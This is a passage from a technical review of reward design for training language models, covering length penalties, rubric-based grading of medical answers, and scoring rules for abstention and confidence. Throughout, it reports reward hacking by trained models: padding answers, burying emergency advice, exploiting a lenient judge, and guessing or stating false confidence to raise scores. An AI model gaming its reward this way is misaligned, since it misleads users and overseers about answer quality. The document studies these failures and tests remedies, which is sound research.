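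The repair in the third row applies the penalty only to outputs that pass a quality threshold, and only to tokens above a budget. In the fourth row, the budget comes from the shorter of the good outputs for the same prompt, and the length penalty applies only when at least two outputs are good enough to compare. The same judge contributed to the reward and the final scores, so the improvements may look somewhat larger than they are, but the loss of written reasoning doesn't depend on the judge.

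Even a very small penalty may cause such a collapse. Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in several runs, all with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. They varied the weight of a separate length term for wrong answers, and all three runs with this term collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 88.8% to between 62% and 66%, and response length fell from 5,553 tokens to between about 900 and 1,450.

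Lee and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalization. When every attempt in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation makes a length weight of 0.01 as strong as one of 0.1. This explanation is less certain than the result, because the length term has opposite signs in the published formula and the analysis. The result is also uncertain, because one of the two runs without the term collapsed too. If every run had an even chance of collapsing, three collapses in a row would happen one time in eight. However, Lee and colleagues also report that training collapsed under other rewards with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers, while it mostly stayed stable under rewards with a length threshold. Wrong answers on the same side of a threshold get equal scores, so there is usually no difference for GRPO to magnify.

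Proportional penalties can work. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a penalty of 0.5 · ℓ/L, together with zero reward for cut-off answers, reduced the average length from 115 tokens to 17 on a yes-or-no task about stories. Accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%, so most of the reasoning on this task was apparently unnecessary.

### Exact targets

Some developers want users to be able to set the length themselves. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each problem, with a random target N between 100 and 4,000, and trained a small model on

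reward = c − 0.0003 · (distance between ℓ and N).

The penalty rewards filler when a response is shorter than the target. If a model reaches the answer after 1,000 tokens and the target is 2,000, adding any 1,000 tokens raises the reward by 0.3. The penalty can also outweigh correctness. With a target of 4,000, a correct response of 500 tokens scores 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, while a wrong response of exactly 4,000 tokens scores 0.

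The trained model missed its length targets by about 3% on mathematics problems, and its accuracy was about one percentage point lower than when the same model was trained without them. Aggarwal and Welleck note that the model may use extra tokens on simple problems. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* likewise argues that a model can fill an exact budget with repetition, but doesn't measure this.

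Aggarwal and Welleck then trained the model further with a maximum in place of an exact target:

reward = c · (α(N − ℓ) + 0.5), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If α stays at 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 at exactly N tokens and nothing at 1,667 or more tokens over N. Shorter correct answers earn more, up to a cap of 1 at 1,667 tokens under N, and wrong answers earn 0 at any length. The new version matched the accuracy of the model trained without length targets, often with as little as half the tokens of the exact-target version.

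Other developers have adopted both exact length targets and maximum lengths. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses exact targets but chooses them from a short list, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make them easier to learn. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with exact targets for about 300 steps, to teach the model to control its output length, and then with maximums for about 100 steps, to save tokens.

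### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

If a length penalty applies only to correct answers, a wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is. The rule also lowers the gain in accuracy needed to justify more reasoning on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the penalty is 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens, and a model that has written 4,000 tokens could write 1,000 more. If the penalty applies to every answer, the extra reasoning has to raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points to break even. If it applies only to correct answers, raising the chance of success from p to p + g changes the expected reward from 0.80p to 0.75(p + g), so the break-even gain is p/15. That is 4 percentage points when p is 60%, and 1 percentage point when p is 15%.

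However, training compares each attempt with the rest of its group, which changes the effective length penalty again. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for the reward c · (1 − γℓ). Suppose two of eight attempts at a hard problem are correct, one after 6,000 tokens and one after 10,000. With the same penalty per token, they earn 0.7 and 0.5. The group's mean is 0.15, so they are 0.55 and 0.35 above it. Without a length penalty, both would be 0.75 above it. The penalty therefore cuts the training signal for the longer solution by more than half, even though only one correct answer was shorter. If the trainer still compared correctness across all eight attempts but compared lengths only among the correct ones, the two signals would be 0.85 and 0.65.

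This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division undoes most of the loss, making the two advantages 2.1 and 1.3, compared with 1.7 each without a penalty. The problem is therefore more serious for methods that skip this step.

Peng and colleagues calculate the advantages for correctness and length separately, compare lengths only among correct answers, and multiply the length part by the share of attempts that were correct. Length then counts for little on hard problems. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on the 2025 AIME:

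| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Full method | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| Without the adjustment for difficulty | 21.9% | 8,992 |
| Without the separate comparison | 25.4% | 11,111 |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 4.6-point gap between the full method and the version without the difficulty adjustment is about 1.4 problems. With a second starting model, the model trained with the full method used 24% fewer tokens than the one trained without a penalty but scored one point lower.

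Length penalties can lower scores more on easy problems than on hard ones. In the same experiments, an ordinary linear penalty lowered scores by 1.7 points on the AIME compared with training without a penalty, but by 9 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems, where answers shrank from 1,921 tokens to 421. Li, Lou and colleagues found the same pattern with a penalty that compares each correct answer's length with its group's average. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME stayed at about 41%, but on MATH500 it fell from 87.2% to 76.0% with a weak penalty and 60.5% with a stronger one. When nearly every attempt at a problem is correct, rewards differ almost entirely because of length, so the pressure to be brief is greatest on easy problems.

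Li, Lou and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a multiplication:

reward = quality / (1 + α · ℓ / average length in the group)

They set α low enough that good answers of typical length keep a positive advantage. This raised accuracy on the AIME from 41.0% to 44.0% and reduced length from 12,885 tokens to 8,760. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.7% with less than half the tokens. The formula also works when quality is a matter of degree, because brevity scales the reward for quality, so a poor answer gains little by being short.

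Lee and colleagues kept an added bonus for short correct answers but reduced it automatically whenever accuracy dropped. On MATH500, their model used 62% fewer tokens than the original at comparable accuracy.

*GDPO* tested a gate and separate normalization together. The reward was one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a wrong answer within the limit earned as much as a correct one over it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to stay within the limit in about 100 steps, while its accuracy dipped. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which originally scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of answers.

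| Who gets the length point | Terms normalized together | Terms normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer within the limit | 50.2% correct, 2.1% too long | 53.1% correct, 0.2% too long |
| Only correct answers within the limit | 53.3% correct, 29.2% too long | 57.7% correct, 12.3% too long |

Only the combination of the two repairs beat the original model's accuracy, and it did so by letting more answers exceed the length limit. Without the gate, cutting the weight of the length point from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. With the gate, lowering the weight relaxed the limit steadily, so developers could use the weight to choose how much length to allow.

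## Checklist grading of language model answers

A program can check a kernel's output or the answer to a competition problem, but not whether a reply to a worried patient is good advice. For open-ended tasks, developers write a rubric, which is a weighted checklist of criteria for each prompt. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Criteria that describe what a good answer does have positive weights, and those that describe mistakes have negative weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose makers seem to use rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation.

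*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways of turning a checklist into a reward. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall score. In explicit aggregation, which is more common, a formula adds up the separate verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard version:

reward = (sum of wᵢ · sᵢ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive wᵢ), clipped to the range from 0 to 1

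Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge's verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. An answer can earn at most the sum of the positive weights, so the upper limit never takes effect and the clip acts only as a floor at 0.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, has the best-known scoring rule of this kind. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes clipping the score of each answer, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes averaging over questions and mentions no clipping. When an answer's penalties exceed its points, clipping its score hides how far below zero it fell.

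### Compensation and the floor

One prompt in the training data comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth a total of 233 points. Listing concrete urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has just said, is worth 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain is worth 7. An answer that includes only the last two items scores 15/233 = 0.064, while one that includes only the warning signs scores 10/233 = 0.043. Because the points are summed, a model can make up for an omission that could kill the patient by including two statements that almost any answer would contain.

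The floor causes a different problem. Suppose a rubric has 20 points of positive criteria, an 8-point penalty for a wrong dose and a 10-point penalty for telling someone with an emergency to wait. The table compares three scoring rules. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the last one, which gives points for every mistake avoided and divides the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

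| Answer | Points | Clipped | Unclipped | Credit for avoided mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 8 points, no mistakes | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Same, with the wrong dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Same, with both mistakes | −10 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.21 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

Under the clipped rule, once the wrong dose has cancelled the 8 points, telling the patient to wait does not lower the score further. Correcting only the dose in the answer with both mistakes would not raise its score above 0 either.

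*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, allows negative scores because an answer that adds fabrications to an error is worse than an unhelpful one. In GRPO training, this rule is equivalent to the one in the last column. In the example, the unclipped score equals points / 20 and the last column equals (points + 18) / 38. GRPO's normalization removes the shift and the scale, so the two rules give identical advantages, and only clipping changes what the model learns.

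Removing the floor helps only if the judge recognizes mistakes, and judges seem to recognize mistakes less reliably than good points. *MA-Bench* (2026), which grades military planning briefs, compared its judge with a panel of four planners on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.54 overall but only 0.37 and 0.21 on the two classes of penalty. The planners also agreed less with each other on penalties. Confusing wording was part of the problem, because a "pass" on a penalty means the mistake is present.

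### Higher coverage and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the effects of training a model on the standard sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 300 steps of GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. These rubrics have about 30 positive criteria each, so the floor had no effect. Doubao-mini, a small ByteDance model, judged the answers during training, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results.

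Each model received two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each case, the kind of checklist used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' separate consensus criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

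The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. When a user writes only "My baby has a fever", it replies with 10,890 characters and fails both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be too wordy. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. This happens because the sum awards a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have, whereas a reminder to drink water is easy to add. Small edits to the untrained model's answers reveal the same incentive.

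The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Version | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Criteria reweighted | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty of 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

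Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved them. They were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so this doesn't fully rule out length as a cause. All the runs had a length penalty like *DAPO*'s that increased gradually from 4,096 tokens, but an average answer of 11,700 characters is probably about 3,000 tokens, too short to trigger it.

The reweighted version tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting criteria and duplicates, and turned the few criteria that rewarded needless tests into small penalties. This did not help. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour, restored most of the lost appropriateness with a coefficient of 0.04, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

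To test whether the data was at fault, the researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate the answers released with RubricHub, without any reward. Its appropriateness score rose to 66.3, so the training data can improve a model's advice, and the harm came from using the checklists as an additive reward.

The control for the judge is weaker. Appropriateness fell under all three judges, by 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 with Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%, so the decline is not an artifact of one grader. But Doubao-mini was the judge in every training run, and the model may partly have learned to exploit its leniency. On the physicians' positive criteria, the share of verdicts where Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek-V4-Pro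 rejected rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after.

### Groups that count only when complete

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. A group has the combined weight of its criteria and counts only if all of them hold:

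reward = (sum of the weights of complete groups) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. With the plain sum, raising pᵢ by a small amount raises the expected reward by wᵢ / W times that amount, where W is the sum of all weights. With groups, the rate becomes

(W_k / W) · (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group),

where W_k is the weight of the group that contains criterion i.

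In the car accident example, the group for recognizing the emergency has 59 of the 233 points. Suppose it contains four criteria. If the model meets each of the other three 90% of the time, the rate for the fourth is 0.253 · 0.9³ = 0.185. If it meets each of them only 30% of the time, the rate is 0.007. With the plain sum, a criterion worth 10 points always has a rate of 0.043. Compared with the plain sum, grouping therefore rewards the fourth criterion more than four times as much when the model usually meets the other three, and about a sixth as much when it usually misses them.

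Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence naming something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The clause covers faults that no criterion mentions. Extra advice can't make up for a failure within the same group. In practice, the model that forms the groups rewrites each one as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict on that paragraph instead of multiplying verdicts on individual criteria.

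| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall score for the original checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost, and gained more coverage. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, it scored 45.8 for appropriateness against 29.5 for the weighted sum. The all-or-nothing rule does not seem essential, because partial credit and a single overall score did about as well. None of the better versions gives a separate reward for each criterion.

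All of these scores remain far below the untrained model's 54.1. The group scores are still added together, so one group can compensate for another. In the car accident example, an answer that fails to recognize the emergency but completes the other three groups receives 174/233, or 75% of the full reward. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric also averaged 9,800 characters, since adding material still raises the reward. When the researchers repeated the training and tracked appropriateness on 300 prompts, it fell under the weighted sum from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. Under ProRubric, it was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 by step 300.

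Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty of 0.01 gave a better compromise, with coverage of 30.5 and appropriateness of 48.0. The same penalty barely helped the weighted sum.

Results in other fields varied. On four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition and addressing the main request first, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better than the weighted sum in all four fields. In science, regrouping the original criteria or rewriting them one by one recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5. ProRubric did slightly worse on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions that rewards broad coverage.

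### Missing criteria or the wrong way of adding them

Mahmoud and colleagues had already found a similar reversal but explained it differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics from RubricHub with a fairly reliable judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubrics in hand, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics:

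| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require something to be absent, such as errors or invented details, had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is much easier to list facts that an answer should contain than to list all the ways it can be bloated or subtly wrong.

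This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say, and each configuration had only one training run. They suggest an experiment that adds targeted criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar one. Its researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This criterion had as much weight as an average ProRubric group. The table shows the effect on appropriateness.

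| Reward | Without the added criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The added criterion gains 8.2 points with the weighted sum and 6.3 with ProRubric. Grouping gains 10.8 points without the added criterion and 8.9 with it. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and their effects largely add up. Together the two repairs recover 17.1 of the 28.1 lost points. This is a favourable test of the missing-criteria explanation, because the added criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. But the best causal evidence in either paper is the comparison that changed only the grouping and kept every criterion's wording, and it shows that how the criterion scores are combined matters on its own.

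The two explanations also depend on each other. A plain sum rewards extra material, and without a criterion against padding, nothing offsets that reward. A single penalty for padding won't help much if a model can offset it with three more facts, so the weight of the added criterion probably mattered as much as its content. A plain sum doesn't always do damage, as the improvement in writing shows.

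An inaccurate judge is a third cause. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and less accurate judge. Early in the medical run, the three reference judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. With the better judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the fall in overall quality was less than half as large.

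### Scoring a random part of the checklist

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still sums the criteria in a checklist, but drops a random 30% or 50% of them at each training step and scores all 16 answers to the prompt on the rest. A model that has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary then gets credit for being "well-organized" only on some steps. Evaluation always uses the full checklist.

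Every 20 training steps, Yang and colleagues had the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to unseen benchmark questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

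| Model and field | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly convincing, but those in medicine could be due to chance. Nearly all the figures are each based on a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. One run averaged 26.2. The other averaged 23.1, which is slightly below the score of the run without dropout.

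Random dropping doesn't remove the incentive to compensate. If every criterion has the same chance of staying in, an answer's average score in points is a fixed fraction of its full score, so the answer that earns most on the full checklist still earns most on average. Dropout does add noise to the training signal, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, so the model takes longer to reach the reward's bad optimum. The results fit this account. The best scores during training were about the same with and without dropout, but scores then declined more slowly with it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with 50% dropout.

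In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separate the answers in a group gave a worse result still.

Checklists often contain several criteria that test the same thing. If two such criteria are each dropped independently with a 50% chance, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from comparing the second run of each method on the 4-billion-parameter medical model. In the first runs, dropping criteria independently scored 1.1 points higher.

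Since the peaks are so similar, stopping at the right moment would achieve about as much as dropout. That moment is hard to find because the training judge's score keeps rising and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of when the reference judges rated the answers highest.

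### What gates cost

A gate, which cancels all other credit after one failure, also creates a new floor. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for clinical advice, sets an answer's score to zero if it contains any critical error. This is a sensible way to grade a finished model, but as a training reward it would give the same zero to an answer with one critical error and an answer with three. A false alarm also removes more credit under such a rule. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, cancels all credit for the answer and its positive criteria after a confirmed mistake, but not when the judge's reply is missing or unreadable.

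Gates can also create thresholds where an answer with a higher weighted score earns a lower reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the researchers mark some criteria as essential. The whole reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Suppose an answer has two essential criteria, each with a weight of 0.4, and fully meets an optional one with a weight of 0.2. If the essential criteria score 1 and 0.5, the reward is 0.8. If they both score 0.9, the weighted sum rises to 0.92 but the reward is zero. A model near this boundary therefore gains more by perfecting one essential criterion and letting the other slip to 0.5 than by doing well on both. This problem largely disappears if the judge can only give scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

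ProRubric has a milder version of the same flaw. The group on recognizing the emergency after the car accident fails unless the answer both recommends urgent evaluation and tells the patient not to eat or drink. An answer that sends the patient straight to hospital but omits the advice on eating and drinking loses the same 59 points as one that says there is no hurry.

The other drawback is a sparser training signal. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) contrasts an all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of constraints an answer meets. If a model meets each of 10 criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all of them in about 11% of attempts, and about 60% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. With 30 criteria, only about 1% of groups do, and the rest give GRPO no signal because every attempt in them gets the same reward. In the single-group version of ProRubric,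 all attempts received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of attempts, which may be why its coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups.

Gates also depend on a judge that enforces every part of a requirement. In 36% of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the judge gave credit for a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it. Combining eight criteria into one paragraph gives the judge more chances to make that mistake.

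Partial credit avoids the jumps, but how much each criterion counts then also depends on how widely the judge spreads its scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly score good answers above bad ones on every criterion, but by a wider margin on some criteria than on others. If it gives good and bad answers 9 and 3 out of 10 on one criterion but 7 and 6 on another, meeting the first earns six times as much, even when the rubric weights them equally. A single overall score for the whole checklist needs neither gates nor weights, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* it did as well as ProRubric in medicine. But developers can't tell from such a score which criterion an answer failed, and finding that out is much of the reason for using a checklist.

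## Scoring rules for answering, abstaining and stating confidence

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. As with gambles below a bonus threshold, the shape of the reward makes the guess worthwhile, here because a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining.

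Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading is a major reason models keep producing plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way.

Used as a training reward, the same rule trains the model to guess. Suppose that in 16 attempts at an obscure question, the model guesses wrong ten times, says "I don't know" five times and makes one lucky guess. GRPO gives the lucky guess an advantage of 3.9 and every other attempt −0.26, so the update discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer.

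### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target t, putting it in the instructions, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. A correct answer still earns 1 and abstaining 0. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t.

| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at p = 60% | At p = 80% | At p = 95% |
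|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper gives 2 as the penalty for a target of 75%, but that penalty puts the threshold at 67%. Some school exams have long used such penalties. For example, deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer makes blind guessing among five options score zero on average.

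Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and an error 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above t. These scores are the earlier ones multiplied by 1 − t, plus t, and GRPO's normalization removes both the scaling and the shift.

The best behaviour switches at t from always abstaining to always answering, but the best available average score changes slope there without jumping. With a target of 75%, answering earns 0.04 on average at a confidence of 76% and −0.04 at 74%. A model that lands on the wrong side of the target by one percentage point therefore loses very little. Larger misjudgements lose much more, especially at high targets. Suppose a model's confidence is 80% but its real chance of being right is 60%. Under the 75% target, answering would earn 0.2 points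 on average if the confidence were accurate, but it actually loses 0.6. With a confidence of 95%, a target of 90% and the same real chance of 60%, the average loss is 3 points. An underconfident model loses only the points it could have earned by answering, which is never more than 1 per question.

Training with the penalty can correct some of this, because the updates depend on how often the answers are right, not on the model's confidence. The correction may not carry over to new kinds of questions. Grader errors also move the threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grade some benchmarks and may accept a bluff. If the target threshold is t and the grader passes a fraction f of wrong answers, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (t − f)/(1 − f). With a target of 50% and a grader that passes one wrong answer in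 five, the real threshold is 37.5%.

The penalty also gives a model no reward for improvements that leave its accuracy below t. With a target of 50%, a model that improves from 20% to 45% on some type of question gains nothing, because abstaining is still its best choice. If it abstains on every attempt, GRPO has no learning signal. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) describes this loss of signal in training with error penalties and proposes a fix.

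### Models trained to abstain

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. Granite, a 2-billion-parameter model, almost never abstained when the reward was −0.5 and got 49% of the questions right. At 0.3 it abstained on every question. A model would behave like this if it were about equally unsure of every question, because abstaining would then become the better choice on all of them at about the same reward. Qwen3-4B changed more gradually, abstaining on 41% of the questions at a reward of 0.3, and the share of all questions it got wrong fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. It was right on about 83% of the questions it answered, though it also abstained on some it would have answered correctly.

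The same training did not work on open-ended questions because the original model produced "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. The problem was therefore in the learning process rather than in the reward's optimum.

A fixed penalty also builds a single threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that an earlier method, TruthRL, uses a penalty of 1, which means a threshold of 50%, and that another, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper instead trains one model to follow many targets, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had in mind. If the instructions state the target, one model can be best at every target. If the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the penalty.

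*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on search agents, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. The researchers first estimate how often a model that never abstains gets the question right, and make the reward for abstaining larger when this is rare. A further penalty reduces the reward if the agent refuses too often across a batch. On a question with an estimated success rate of 10%, abstaining can earn about 0.9. If a correct answer earns 1, the agent has little to gain from learning to find it.

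### Squared and logarithmic penalties

An abstention reveals only that the model's confidence is below some threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with each answer, and train it on

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

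p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals its probability p of being correct. An error of 10 percentage points in q lowers the expected reward by only 0.01. When q = p, the expected reward is p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward.

The logarithmic penalty is another standard way to score forecasts. It adds ln q to the reward if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. This also makes honesty the best policy for any given answer, but the expected reward with honest confidence is now

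p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p).

| Chance of being right, p | Expected reward, squared penalty | Expected reward, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns exactly 0. The model therefore does better to write nonsense and state zero confidence in it whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In effect, the rule contains a threshold for abstaining that nobody chose. Below 27%, the average reward for the model's best answer even falls as its chance of being right rises.

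Damani and colleagues prove when this problem arises. Take any reward of the form λc − S(q, c), where λ is the reward for a correct answer and S the penalty on the stated confidence. Honest confidence earns the most for every answer if and only if S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest at q = p. Given honest confidence, an answer that is more likely to be right never earns less if and only if

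S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1.

The reward for being right, λ, must be at least as large as the extra confidence penalty for being right rather than wrong, at every stated confidence p. For the squared penalty, this extra penalty is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic penalty, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at p = 1% and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no λ is large enough.

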